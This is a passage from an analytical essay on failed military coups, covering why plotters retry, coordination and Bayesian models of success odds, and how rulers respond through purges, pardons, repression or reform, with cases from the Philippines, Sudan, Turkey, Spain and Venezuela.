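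That attempt was the largest. Honasan's movement fought alongside officers loyal to Marcos, whom it had helped overthrow. Rebel planes attacked the presidential palace, and rebel soldiers held part of Manila's business district for days. American jets flew over the city in support of Aquino, and the government regained control.

Two factions separately failed to overthrow Aquino and then joined forces, which suggests they had learned that neither could win alone. A dataset organised by country would obscure this by showing the attempts as one series of retries. Failure evidently did not discourage the factions, at least for three years. But their larger joint attempt failed too, and the attempts against Aquino ended after a smaller mutiny in October 1990.

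In Sudan, the leaders of the best-known failed coups did not get another chance. In July 1971, officers with communist links held President Nimeiri for three days before loyal troops freed him. Another group briefly seized the radio station in September 1975. The government executed the leaders of both attempts. Nimeiri's own defence minister removed him in a coup on 6 April 1985, during mass protests. Omar al-Bashir, who took power in 1989, survived an attempt by a group of officers in April 1990 and ruled for another 29 years, until his own generals removed him, also during mass protests.

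Albrecht and colleagues' Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, which covers 1950 to 2017, separates coups "from above", by leading officers, from coups "from below", by lower ranks. Lower-ranking officers failed to overthrow both Nimeiri and Bashir, and top officers later succeeded. But rank cannot be the whole explanation, since Nimeiri was a colonel and Bashir a brigadier when they seized power themselves.

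Sometimes the people who put down a coup make the next attempt. In Niger, soldiers attacked the presidential palace on 31 March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration, and the presidential guard under General Abdourahamane Tchiani stopped them. In July 2023 Tchiani and the guard detained Bazoum and took power. In Sudan, the army command defeated an attempt in September 2021 and removed the civilian prime minister five weeks later. Officers who defeat a coup are well placed to learn from it, because they see which units moved and how long the ruler was exposed, and they keep their commands afterwards.

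Coup datasets probably miss some retries by the original plotters, because a coup must come from inside the state and failed plotters have usually lost their posts or left the country. The *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* appendix counts an attempt led by former officers only if serving soldiers helped carry it out from the beginning, not if units joined after the fighting had started. Colonel Cayard, who shelled the Haitian palace in 1970, had helped plan the summer before to seize power if a heart attack left the president unable to rule. After his ships failed to set off a wider rebellion, he sailed to the American base at Guantánamo Bay with 118 crewmen, and all but one obtained asylum in the United States. If they had returned to Haiti armed, most datasets would have recorded a raid by exiles rather than a second coup attempt.

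Burkina Faso shows how unreliable reported plots are as evidence of retries. Coups succeeded there in January and September 2022. The government formed after the second said it had foiled coups in September 2023 and April 2025. Both claims rest mainly on the government's word. Nobody openly moved to take power in either case, so these count as plots, which rulers sometimes invent. If the plots were real, parts of the army have wanted to remove the ruler for years, but the plots still would not be retries in the strict sense, because the last overt attempt had succeeded.

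Some countries see no further attempts after a single failure. Senegal has had no coup attempt since that of Prime Minister Mamadou Dia in 1962. Balaji notes that Senegal has never had a successful coup, although it has experienced separatist violence and shares a French colonial past and ethnic divisions with neighbours that have had many. In Kenya, air force soldiers failed to seize power in August 1982, and nobody has made an overt attempt since. Both countries may have been at low risk all along, so the lack of further attempts doesn't show that the failures deterred other officers.

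### Why an attempt with good prospects can fail

Naunihal Singh, the critic of coup contagion, argues in his book *Seizing Power* that coups are usually not contests of strength. If he is right, a failed coup is weaker evidence that the plotters lacked strength. According to a review in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, Singh assembled a database of all known attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed Ghanaian officers who had fought for or against several coups. He tested two common views against this evidence and found both unconvincing. One treats a coup as a battle, decided by tactics and the balance of forces. The other treats it as a kind of election, in which officers support the side they prefer.

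Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they joined the side that seemed more likely to win.

An officer whose unit is too small to decide the outcome has reason to join the side he expects to win. He may strongly prefer one government to the other, but his choice affects only whether he ends up among the winners or the losers. If he would gain as much from being on the winning side as he would lose from being on the losing side, he should join the coup whenever he thinks it has a better than 50% chance of succeeding. When everyone reasons this way, a coup in the same army will probably succeed if officers expect it to, because they will join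 it, and will probably fail if they expect it to fail.

A small difference in one commander's willingness to rebel can decide whether a coup succeeds. Suppose an army has ten commanders. The first will rebel alone, the second will join if at least one other has moved, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first commander's rebellion brings in the second, then the third, and eventually the whole army. But if the second commander also needs two others to move first, nobody follows the first, and the coup fails with nine of the ten commanders apparently loyal. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example of this kind in 1978 to explain why one crowd may riot while a similar one does not.

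The first commander needed only one more ally, although the failed coup would look hopeless to an outsider. If he had won over the second commander in advance, their two units would have moved together and all the others would have followed.

Plotters care about radio stations and senior officers because both can reassure everyone else that the coup is winning. In April 1989, junior officers kidnapped Haiti's ruler and offered the presidency to Major General Hérard Abraham. According to the *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* appendix, their attempt collapsed when he refused. If he had accepted, other commanders would have had reason to think the coup would succeed.

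The interviews are weaker evidence than they may seem. "I joined the side that was going to win, to protect my men" is a convenient explanation for an officer who backed a coup and later had to justify himself, and people often think in hindsight that the winner was obvious. Singh's theory also rests on other evidence, and it explains why coups can end with little fighting. But War on the Rocks notes that scholars have rarely studied failed coups closely, so there is little independent work to check the theory against.

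If expectations matter this much, accidents can decide a coup. The political scientist Harvey Kebschull emphasised accidental causes in *Operation "Just Missed"*, his 1994 article on failed coups. In Haiti in 1989, a faster drive to the airport or an earlier flight might have put General Avril out of the country before his guards could rescue him.

Accidents show that a failed attempt may have had a good chance of succeeding, but they don't show that most failed attempts did. People who fail have reason to blame bad luck, and historians remember near misses because they make good stories. Successful coups must depend on accidents too, but fewer people ask how they might have gone wrong.

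A failed coup can even reveal that the ruler is weak. On 30 June 1990, a faction of Zambia's army announced on the radio that it had taken power. Powell and colleagues describe crowds in the streets of the capital celebrating President Kaunda's reported removal. The rest of the army did not join the rebels and the coup failed, but people could now see how unpopular Kaunda was. He agreed to multiparty elections and lost them in 1991.

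### How much a failure should lower the odds

*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) presents a mathematical model in which many officers would like to join a coup, but only if enough others join too. They are unsure how strong the regime is. When it survives an attempt, they all learn that it is relatively strong, and each knows that the others have learned this too.

That shared knowledge can stop coups even if officers later become much more dissatisfied. Before the first test, nobody can rule out that a handful of rebels could bring down the regime. Some officers may therefore rebel without much support, and others may join because they expect this. Once the regime has survived, everyone knows that a handful is not enough. If each officer expects nobody else to rebel, none has a reason to rebel, however angry they are.

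Little's model also has other equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour, in which coups still occur after the first period. It is therefore consistent with both Kenya, where attempts stopped, and the Philippines, where they grew. The model helps explain how failure can deter people, but it is of little use in predicting when it will. It also predicts that conditions which seem to invite coups may have an ambiguous effect on regimes that have survived their early years, possibly because a poor and unpopular regime that is still standing must have some other source of strength.

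A numerical example shows how much one failure should change a plotter's mind. Suppose a group of officers does not know whether the ruler's guard is unreliable or loyal. If it is unreliable, they have a 70% chance of success, and if it is loyal, only 20%. They consider the two equally likely, so their overall chance is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%.

They try and fail. A failure was possible in either case, but it was more likely if the guard was loyal (80%) than if it was unreliable (30%). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the probability that the guard is unreliable is now

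(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 27%.

If nothing else has changed, the chance that a second attempt succeeds is therefore

0.27 × 70% + 0.73 × 20% ≈ 34%.

So one failure is real evidence, but it lowers the odds by only about 11 percentage points. Repeated failures lower them further:

| Failures so far | Chance that the guard is unreliable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success by then | The same, if every attempt had an independent 45% chance |
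|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 27% | 34% | 64% | 70% |
| 2 | 12% | 26% | 73% | 83% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 79% | 91% |

The last two columns differ because the attempts share an unknown condition, the guard's loyalty. Three independent attempts with a 45% chance each would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The chance falls to 73% when the guard's loyalty is the same in all three attempts. Multiplying the failure rates together as if the attempts were independent therefore overstates the benefit of trying again.

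What a failed coup implies about the next attempt also depends on who makes it. If the unknown is whether the guard is loyal, each failure should discourage every group of plotters, because they all face the same guard. But if the unknown is the plotters' own competence, one group's failure is no evidence about the next group, and three unrelated groups would have an 83% chance of at least one success between them. Officers who watch a coup fail may not know which case applies, and they have an obvious motive to think the previous group was incompetent.

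Whether a drop from 45% to 34% prevents a second attempt depends on what the plotters stand to lose. Zhu finds that the expected chance of success strongly affects whether anyone attempts a coup, and the formula in the first section gives the cut-off. Suppose a plotter places no value on the status quo. If he would lose two-thirds as much by failing as he would gain by winning, he needs a chance above 40%, so he would try once and then stop. If he would lose 40% as much, he needs about 29%, so he would try twice. If he would lose a quarter as much or less, he would keep trying, because the chance of success in this example always stays above 20%.

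After a first failure, an officer who expects to be arrested anyway has less to lose, so he might try again at odds he would have rejected the first time. The example also assumes that the same people are still free to try and that the ruler does nothing in response. Either assumption could be wrong, because rulers also learn from failed coups.

### What can raise the chance again

The calculation treats a failure as a single piece of information, but plotters often find out why they failed. This can matter more than the failure itself. Suppose that in both cases, loyal guard or unreliable guard, there was a 10% chance that the rebels' radio transmitter would break down and that this alone would ruin the coup. The rebels fail and discover that the transmitter was the cause. A breakdown was equally likely in both cases, so they have learned nothing about the guard. If they can make sure that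 the transmitter works next time, their chance of success is

45% / 0.9 = 50%.

They have failed once, but their prospects are better than before. The same would be true of the commander in the earlier example who learned that he was one ally short. Honasan's movement and the Marcos loyalists made a similar correction by joining forces in 1989, but their coup attempt still failed.

What plotters learn from a failure can also become partly outdated, because guards change and rulers grow old. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that something makes the guard once again equally likely to be loyal or unreliable. Five years after a single failure, the chance of success would have risen from 34% to about 41%. The idea that plotters' prospects change with conditions fits the LSE students' study, which found that rapid changes in political and economic conditions predicted coups more reliably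 than long-run levels alone.

Mass protest is one change that could matter quickly. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* presents a model in which citizens and elites are both unsure whether others will act against the same ruler. A large protest publicly reveals what many citizens privately think. Each general learns that the ruler is unpopular and knows that the others have learned it too. Because of this publicity, elites react to protests more strongly than the information alone would justify. Sudan's generals moved against Nimeiri in 1985 and Bashir in 2019 during mass protests, many years after other officers had tried and failed.

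Plotters have to judge all of these reasons for trying again themselves, usually in secret and with nobody to contradict them. A broken transmitter is easy to identify, but a commander who promised to help and then stayed in his barracks may have overslept or may have decided that the coup was going to lose. If he overslept, the plotters should keep their original estimate of their chances. If he expected the coup to lose, his absence is also evidence about every other commander who was making the same decision, and the plotters' chance next time is lower than they would like to believe.

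## Punishing plotters or buying them off

After a failed coup, the next plotter has to consider his chance of success, what will happen to him if he loses, and what his life will be like if he does nothing. The ruler has a lot of control over the last two. He can execute failed plotters or pardon them, reward the officers who stayed loyal, or sack people he merely suspects. Officers who took no part in the coup judge their own prospects by what he does.

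### What an officer needs before he will try

Let *W* be the value to an officer of winning, *F* the value of failing and *Q* the value of staying quiet. If his chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. It beats staying quiet when

*p* > (*Q* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*).

This is the plotter's formula from the first section, rewritten so that failure has a value of its own, which can be good or bad. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to an officer, staying quiet 40 and failing −60. He then needs a better than 62.5% chance of success. The ruler can change that number in several ways:

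| What the ruler does | *W* | *Q* | *F* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 100 | 40 | −60 | 62.5% |
| Punishes failed plotters mildly | 100 | 40 | 20 | 25% |
| Punishes failed plotters more harshly | 100 | 40 | −140 | 75% |
| Does favours for loyal officers | 100 | 60 | −60 | 75% |
| Purges so widely that loyal officers are in danger | 100 | −20 | −60 | 25% |

In this example, mild punishment and an indiscriminate purge both narrow the gap between how people fare if they stay loyal and how they fare if they join a coup that fails. Mild punishment makes failure bearable, while the purge puts even loyal people in danger.

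Favours that make loyalty 20 points better raise the threshold as much as punishment that makes failure 80 points worse. But the ruler has to give favours to every officer who might plot, year after year, whereas he only has to punish when somebody tries and fails. Favours also work only if officers expect them to last, and a ruler who feels safer next year may stop giving them.

Besides affecting the threshold, a purge lowers a coup's chance of success by removing people who could have joined it. This doesn't necessarily make the ruler safe. Suppose the officers in the first row of the table think they have a 50% chance. They don't attempt a coup, because they need 62.5%. A wide purge then cuts their chance to 30% and the threshold to 25%, so they now attempt a coup that is less likely to succeed than the one they passed up.

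The value of winning can also vary, since most people who join a coup will not be the new ruler. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power through regime-change coups between 1948 and 2000. The new rulers were more likely to purge civilians than men who commanded troops or security forces. Among those commanders, however, key plotters were significantly more likely to be purged than the rest, having already shown that they were willing to overthrow a ruler.

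In Iraq, for example, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in July 1968 together with two generals, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash. Within a few years he had driven al-Tikriti into exile, where an assassin killed him, and sent Ammash abroad as an ambassador. If a plotter in the first row of the table thought there was a one in five chance that his own side would purge him after winning, and being purged would be as bad for him as failing, winning would be worth only 68 to him. He would need a 78% chance of success instead of 62.5%.

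A failed plotter who expects to be punished anyway has less to lose from another attempt. If he is waiting to be executed, he will try again however unlikely he is to succeed, so the ruler has to keep him from getting the opportunity. A pardon, by contrast, gives him something to lose. Whether he tries again then depends on how good his new life is and whether he expects another pardon.

### Why rulers wait before they purge

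The rulers who most need to purge their officers are often too weak to do it safely. In Uganda, President Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him in 1971. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Officers refused to obey Musharraf's replacement, and within 17 hours they had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

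Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers understand this danger and therefore purge when the risk of a coup is temporarily low. The more common view is that a high risk of a coup leads rulers to purge. Her model has two periods. In the first, the ruler decides how hard to purge, and the officers can respond with an immediate coup that succeeds with probability *p*₁. If they don't, the purge takes effect. The ruler then offers them a share of the state's resources, and they either accept it or attempt a coup.

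Without a purge, the officers' chance of success in the second period would be *p*₂. A purge of size *c* reduces it to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers will put up with the purge as long as this is no lower than the chance they have now, so the largest purge that the ruler can get away with is

*c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

Suppose officers have a 20% chance of a successful coup today but would have a 50% chance next year. The ruler can safely use a purge to cut next year's chance to 20%, because the officers gain nothing by rebelling early. If their chance is 50% in both years, he cannot safely purge them. If they are stronger today than they will be next year, they rebel even without a purge, because they know the ruler will offer them less once they are weaker.

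The purge also makes it cheaper to buy the officers off. Suppose a successful coup would give them 80% of the total resources, with the rest lost. If the coup had a 50% chance of success, the ruler would have to offer them half of that, or 40% of the total, not to attempt it. After the purge, 16% is enough. In this model, a ruler combines the two methods, purging some officers so that he can pay the others less.

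Sudduth assumes that a purge takes time to work, as it did in Pakistan, where the dismissed general's supporters still commanded their troops. She acknowledges that killing many officers could weaken the rest immediately, but says this is rare and requires firm control of the security forces. Her model also gives officers a payoff of zero if their coup fails, however harsh the ruler is, so it explains when rulers purge but not how severely they should punish failure.

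To test the argument, Sudduth collected data on 438 rulers in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. They purged their militaries in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years. Rulers who had come to power in a coup were most likely to purge at the start of their rule, when their estimated risk of being overthrown was lowest. Other rulers were least likely to purge at the start, when their estimated risk was high. Rulers in general also purged more when their estimated risk was below normal for their country.

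These results fit the theory, but the last one supports it less than it seems to. Sudduth estimated each ruler's risk partly from how he took power and how long he had ruled, so that result may just repeat the same pattern. Early purges could also be one reason the early risk was low. The pattern remained when she excluded purges of people connected to the previous government, which is evidence against the suspicion that new rulers were just clearing out the old regime's supporters.

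A failed coup might give a ruler the same kind of opportunity as a successful one. In her doctoral thesis, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Sudduth (writing as Koga, 2013) argues that both kinds of coup temporarily make it harder for officers to coordinate against whoever is in charge. After a failure, everyone has seen that enough of the army will defend the ruler. The same knowledge deters officers in Little's model, and it gives the ruler time to remove people who might otherwise have fought back.

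Even a leader who can purge safely may provoke a response. After taking power in Sudan in 1969, Nimeiri dismissed three officers from the group that had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, led the failed coup of July 1971, which other officers refused to join. The purge provoked a coup attempt that failed, roughly as Sudduth would expect, but Nimeiri spent three days as a prisoner and could easily have been killed.

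### Who loses his post, and how

Most purges are unrelated to a recent coup attempt. *Purging Militaries*, whose dataset builds on Sudduth's, lists 1,007 military purges between 1965 and 2005, under 566 leaders in 116 countries. Powell and Thyne found only about 230 failed coups worldwide over a longer period. In most regions, an autocracy had roughly a one in four chance of at least one purge each year, but in Latin America the chance was 18%.

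The dataset counts any removal of officers or security chiefs, including dismissals for incompetence, and records the apparent reason separately. This is sensible because rulers often accuse a rival of corruption to get rid of him. The dataset also distinguishes violent purges, in which officers are arrested, jailed or killed, from demotions and dismissals. Most leaders never carried out a violent purge, but a few did so many times. Some leaders, including Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, gained control over the armed forces partly by repeatedly dismissing rivals without violence.

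A failed coup makes purges more likely, at least in the cabinet. *The Morning After*, a JOP Blog post in which Laure Bokobza and colleagues summarize their journal article, covers more than 23,000 ministers in dictatorships. In the year after a failed coup, rulers replaced an extra 8 to 11% of the cabinet compared with years without a coup attempt, or two to three more ministers in a cabinet of 25.

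This number is much smaller than the word "purge" suggests, and rulers seem to have chosen carefully. They were more likely to remove vice presidents, deputy prime ministers and ministers responsible for defence or diplomacy, especially those who were new or did not belong to the ruler's party. Loyal veterans with unimportant jobs were no more likely to be removed than usual. In terms of the formula, a selective purge lowers the chance of a coup while leaving most insiders confident that loyalty will keep them safe.

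The finding has also held up under replication. Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reran the analysis of 115 autocracies from 1967 to 2016 and got exactly the same results from the original files. The main conclusions also held when they tried different statistical models and different ways of calculating uncertainty. But the effect of a failed coup was no longer statistically significant in one version, which included every control variable plus measures of rival armed forces.

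Oswald and colleagues also replaced failed coups with the estimated risk of a coup. Higher risk still went with more turnover when they compared each country with itself over time, but not when they compared each leader with himself. The second result roughly fits the idea that leaders respond to coups that have happened and are more cautious when they only fear one. This result doesn't settle the question, because the risk estimate depends on how recently the country had a coup attempt.

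Neither study of ministers shows how many of those removed had been involved in the coup. Both count any minister who was replaced, whether he had helped the plotters or the ruler merely distrusted him. The data also don't show whether a minister who lost his job went to prison.

What happens to plotters matters to anyone considering another attempt. In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) compare dismissal, exile, prison and execution. A person who is dismissed or exiled can stay in touch with his supporters. Execution ends that contact but may anger the supporters enough to act. Prison cuts him off without making him a martyr, so Goldring and Matthews expected rulers to prefer it for the most dangerous people, those who had entered the leadership when the regime began and had their own followers.

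Their data on 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020 show that rulers were indeed more likely to purge these founding members than later arrivals. The data also provide moderate evidence that rulers then tended to imprison them, especially as an alternative to execution. But 16 regimes is a small sample, and the founders who survived long enough to be purged may have differed from the others.

A jailed plotter may also get out and try again, as Rawlings and Honasan did. Executing them would have prevented this, but it might have given their supporters a stronger reason to attempt a coup without them.

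### Repression far beyond the plotters

Ordinary citizens often suffer after a failed coup too. *Deterring threats and settling scores*, by Curtice and Arnon, uses data from 1980 to 2015 on physical integrity rights, which protect people from abuses such as torture, political imprisonment and killing by the state. Governments respected these rights less after both successful and failed coups, and the decline lasted longer after failed ones. Jean Lachapelle's research similarly suggests that repression tends to increase even when a coup removes an autocrat.

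Curtice and Arnon attribute the longer retaliation after a failed coup to a lack of information. The ruler knows that some people inside the state wanted him gone, but not who all of them were. Suppose 100 of 10,000 officials supported the plotters, and investigators have a test that catches 90% of supporters but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. They will correctly identify 90 supporters and falsely accuse 495 other officials, so about 85% of the people they accuse will be innocent.

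Turkey is an extreme case of punishment after a failed coup. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Soldiers blocked bridges in Istanbul and aircraft bombed parliament, but the attempt collapsed by the next day. Around 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied ordering it. Turkey's general staff said that 8,651 soldiers had taken part.

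The authorities suspended about 2,700 judges the following day. Within two weeks the government had dismissed 149 generals and admirals, around 40% of the total. Over the next two years, emergency decrees removed more than 125,000 people from public jobs, including teachers and academics. That is over fourteen people for every soldier who, by the military's own count, had joined the coup. Investigators looked for signs of loyalty to Gülen such as having an account at a particular bank or using a particular messaging app, and evidence of this kind produces many false accusations.

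Nobody has openly attempted a coup since the purge, although the formula implies that it should have made another one more attractive to officers who kept their posts but no longer felt safe. The purge may have reduced the chance of success by more than it reduced the threshold. Erdoğan also acted immediately after a public failure, when few officers would have expected others to join another attempt. The fear of a purge may have mattered more before the failed coup than after it. Many of the plotters reportedly expected to lose their posts at a meeting on military promotions that August, so they had little to gain by staying quiet.

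Purging the security forces may also make them less able to repress civilians. *Purging Militaries* reports that governments which had purged more than 100 officers at once in the previous five years killed fewer civilians. It found no such effect for violent purges in general or for purges of top commanders. Most victims of a very large purge are middle- and lower-ranking officers, who carry out the repression.

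This need not conflict with Curtice and Arnon's result. A government can imprison and torture more people while killing fewer, and most failed coups do not lead to a purge on that scale. But it suggests a drawback that the table omits. A ruler who removes hundreds of officers to prevent a coup may have weakened the army he needs against rebels or a foreign enemy.

### Buying loyalty

Rulers can also try to make loyalty more rewarding. Bove and Rivera found that coups in autocracies were less likely where the ruler shared some influence with insiders through an elected legislature, and more likely where he purged them. This fits the formula, since a seat in the legislature makes staying quiet more valuable and a purge makes it less so.

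The result about purges seems to contradict *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (Easton and Siverson, 2018), which links harsher purges after a failed coup to longer rule for authoritarian leaders. Timing could explain the difference. A purge in an ordinary year may push officers into a coup they had been putting off, while one right after a failed coup hits them when they are least able to respond. The rulers who carried out the harshest purges may also have been strong already and would have lasted longer anyway.

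Evidence on whether military spending protects rulers from coups is mixed. Sudduth found that coups were less likely to succeed in countries with larger military budgets, but Easton and Siverson found no gain in rulers' survival from changes in military spending after a failed coup. Officers who get a pay rise just after a coup attempt may learn that they can earn more by frightening the ruler. They may also suspect that he will withdraw the rise once he has replaced enough of them. Pardons have the same credibility problem, because a plotter who thinks the ruler will arrest him later has little reason to behave well in the meantime.

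### What happens when plotters get off lightly

Antonio Tejero, a lieutenant colonel in Spain's Civil Guard, is the standard example of the danger of leniency. In November 1978 the authorities uncovered his plan to seize the prime minister and cabinet. A military court sentenced him to seven months in prison, and he kept his rank. On 23 February 1981 he led about 200 armed guards into parliament and held its members hostage overnight, while a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos opposed the coup on television, and it collapsed the next day.

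Tejero was caught planning to overthrow the government in 1978 but had made no overt move, so his 1981 attempt was not strictly a retry. He had learned, though, that the penalty for plotting was light, and he still had the means to try. If the court had given him the same seven months but ended his career, he would have found it much harder to bring 200 armed men to parliament. Letting him return to uniform may have been a bigger mistake than giving him a short sentence.

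Tejero received 30 years for the second offence and served about half of them. The sentence did not immediately deter all other officers. In October 1982, a few months after the trial, the authorities uncovered another plot in the Spanish military, planned for the day before a general election.

Hugo Chávez, then a lieutenant colonel, led a failed coup in Venezuela in February 1992. The government let him appear on television to tell his men to surrender, and the broadcast made him famous. Officers allied with him failed in a second attempt that November, while he was in prison. President Rafael Caldera pardoned him in 1994, and Chávez won the presidential election in December 1998.

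Chávez's faction therefore tried again while he was being punished, and he gave up coups after he was pardoned. The pardon worked if the aim was to prevent another coup attempt by Chávez, but it failed badly if the aim was to keep him out of power. In the formula, the pardon raised the value of staying quiet, because he could now hope to win office legally. An officer who has a legal career worth 60 and faces a harsh sentence if he fails again needs a 75% chance of success before another coup makes sense.

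Adolf Hitler followed a similar path. He tried to seize power in Munich in November 1923 and used his trial to promote himself. He was sentenced to five years for treason but left prison in December 1924, less than nine months later. He then concentrated on elections, while his party continued to use violence, and was appointed chancellor in January 1933. The Munich putsch would not count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition, because Hitler led a movement outside the state.

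The Philippines offers some support for amnesty. After the first attempt against President Aquino, in July 1986, the army punished some of the soldiers with 30 push-ups, and several more attempts followed. Her successor, Fidel Ramos, negotiated with the rebel officers and offered them an amnesty. One of their leaders, Gregorio Honasan, won a Senate seat in 1995, and his movement signed a peace agreement the same year. The next military uprising came in 2003, when junior officers seized an apartment complex in Manila. Prosecutors accused Honasan of involvement, which he denied.

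The attempts had already stopped in October 1990, so the amnesty cannot have ended them, though it may have helped keep them from starting again. The push-ups and the amnesty were both lenient, but they affected different parts of the formula. The push-ups meant that plotters lost little by failing. The amnesty gave officers a reason to stay out of trouble when they had already learned, over several years, that coups against this government kept failing.

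Leniency can also make a ruler look weak. *Tenure through Tyranny?*, a study of 69 African and Latin American countries between 1990 and 2006, found that rulers were more vulnerable to coups when they responded to dissidents less harshly than observers would normally expect. The study covers dissidents, not failed plotters, but officers could also see an unusually light sentence for a plotter as a sign of weakness.

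These cases are a poor guide to how often leniency backfires, because history books would mostly describe the pardoned plotters who caused trouble again even if few of them did. If Tejero had retired quietly in 1980, almost nobody outside Spain would know his name, and the same is true of pardoned officers who went on to run a farm or a security company. To estimate the odds, researchers would need a list of all failed plotters, with the sentence each received and what he did afterwards.

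A complete list would still leave a problem, because rulers don't hand out pardons at random. A weak government may be lenient because it fears the plotters' friends in the army, and it would be likely to face another coup whatever it did. A strong government may be lenient because leniency carries little risk for it. Cases from weak governments would make mercy look more dangerous than it is, and cases from strong ones would make it look safer.

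### Whether a failed coup pushes a ruler towards democracy

The largest concession a ruler can make is to allow a fair election. Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell argued that a failed coup can lead a dictator to do this, because it warns him that people inside his regime want to remove him and may try again. He may prefer the risk of losing an election to the risk of another coup. They found that in autocracies between 1950 and 2008, a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the probability of democratisation in a given year.

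They also accepted that democratisation remained unlikely and that bad outcomes were much more common. If an autocracy has a 2% chance of becoming democratic each year, doubling that chance for three years raises the total chance over those years from about 6% to about 12%.

Powell later re-examined the finding with colleagues, arguing partly against his own earlier work. Only 13 transitions in the original data came soon after a failed coup, and six of those countries had also had a recent successful coup. In five others the ruler fell in some other way. For example, an assassin killed the Dominican dictator Trujillo, and mass protests drove out Pérez Jiménez in Venezuela and Marcos in the Philippines. That leaves Zambia and Madagascar, and the failed coup in Madagascar was probably a reporting error.

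In some of these countries, the failed coup could not have persuaded the dictator to reform, because he had already gone. The Philippine attempt of July 1986 targeted Aquino, who was already leading the move to democracy. The plotters wanted to restore the old regime, so counting their attempt as a possible cause of democratisation is a mistake.

This mistake is easy to make because the original study dated democratisation to the year a country reached +6 on an index that runs from −10 to +10. Reaching that score can take years of negotiations, new laws and elections, so a coup attempt in the three years beforehand may have been a reaction to reforms already under way.

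Even in Zambia, it is unclear how much the coup attempt of June 1990 influenced President Kaunda. In the days before it, people were protesting against higher food prices, and the security forces killed nearly 30 of them and arrested more than 500. Kaunda had already promised a referendum on whether to allow other parties. The failed coup may have made him act sooner, but he was already under heavy pressure to change course.

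Powell and colleagues think that a failed coup usually pushes a ruler further in the direction he was already going. He learns who his opponents are and gains an excuse to remove them, which helps a reformer as much as a would-be dictator. This is plausible, but their evidence undermines the earlier claim more than it supports the new one. They mainly looked at countries that did become democratic, and a theory that allows for both more democracy and less is informative only if researchers can establish beforehand which way the ruler was heading.

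They also relied on one definition of democracy. Another well-known measure gives 23 transitions after failed coups instead of 13, and they did not examine all of the additional cases. The doubling is still hard to believe, because it rests on so few countries and only one of the original 13 transitions comes close to showing how the effect is supposed to work.

It can be hard to tell whether a concession is real, even while it is happening. In September 1991 Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, appointed his longtime opponent Étienne Tshisekedi as prime minister, and an observer could reasonably have thought a transition had begun. Mobutu sacked him about a month later. An officer who had called off a coup because of the appointment would have given up his chance for a few weeks of reform.

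## When surviving a coup strengthens the ruler

A ruler who has just survived a coup can share power or gather more of it. Thyne and Powell expected fear to push some rulers towards sharing. The political scientists Joan Timoneda, Abel Escribà-Folch and John Chin argue that dictators usually gather more. They study personalisation, in which a ruler takes personal control of appointments, the security forces and the ruling party. War on the Rocks' *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders* draws on their work to warn against assuming that a failed coup weakens its target.

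### What each side learns from a failed coup

Many dictators begin by sharing power with a circle of officers, ministers or party leaders, who want to keep their share. The circle's main means of restraining the dictator is the threat of a coup. Many steps towards personal rule, such as raising a private guard or giving the best commands to relatives, are impossible to hide. In ordinary times, a step like that may provoke the coup the dictator hoped to prevent.

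Timoneda and colleagues think a failed coup loosens this restraint because of what people learn from it. The ruler learns that somebody close to him wants him gone and that his precautions did not stop them, so he has a reason to act. He also learns who his enemies are. Every officer had reasons to pretend to be loyal before the attempt, but commanders had to choose a side once it began. Even those who stayed in barracks revealed something by not joining.

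Insiders who took no part also learn that another faction nearly took over, and that they would probably have lost their positions if it had. They may then put up with a more powerful ruler, because they would rather lose some influence than all of it. Finally, everyone may learn that the ruler is strong, but only if loyal troops clearly defeated the plotters. If the coup failed because of bad luck or bad planning, people learn much less about his strength.

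Sudduth's model implies that a ruler can purge safely while a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed, and that a failed coup creates such a moment. Timoneda and colleagues add that a purge removes only current rivals, so the ruler will want to make his advantage permanent, for example by taking control of promotions.

They also explain why a frightened dictator might avoid concessions. A council or legislature with real power gives his rivals a place to organise, so their promises not to plot are harder to believe. This part of the argument is doubtful, since Bove and Rivera found that autocracies with elected legislatures had fewer coups. A dictator may still prefer personal control because he trusts it more, whether or not it is safer.

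### Personal control before and after

Timoneda and colleagues tested the argument on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. Their sample contains 139 failed coups from Powell and Thyne's data, and they repeated the analysis with 176 from the Colpus dataset. They measured personal control with an existing index of eight items, four about the security forces and four about the ruling party and high office. Scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.48.

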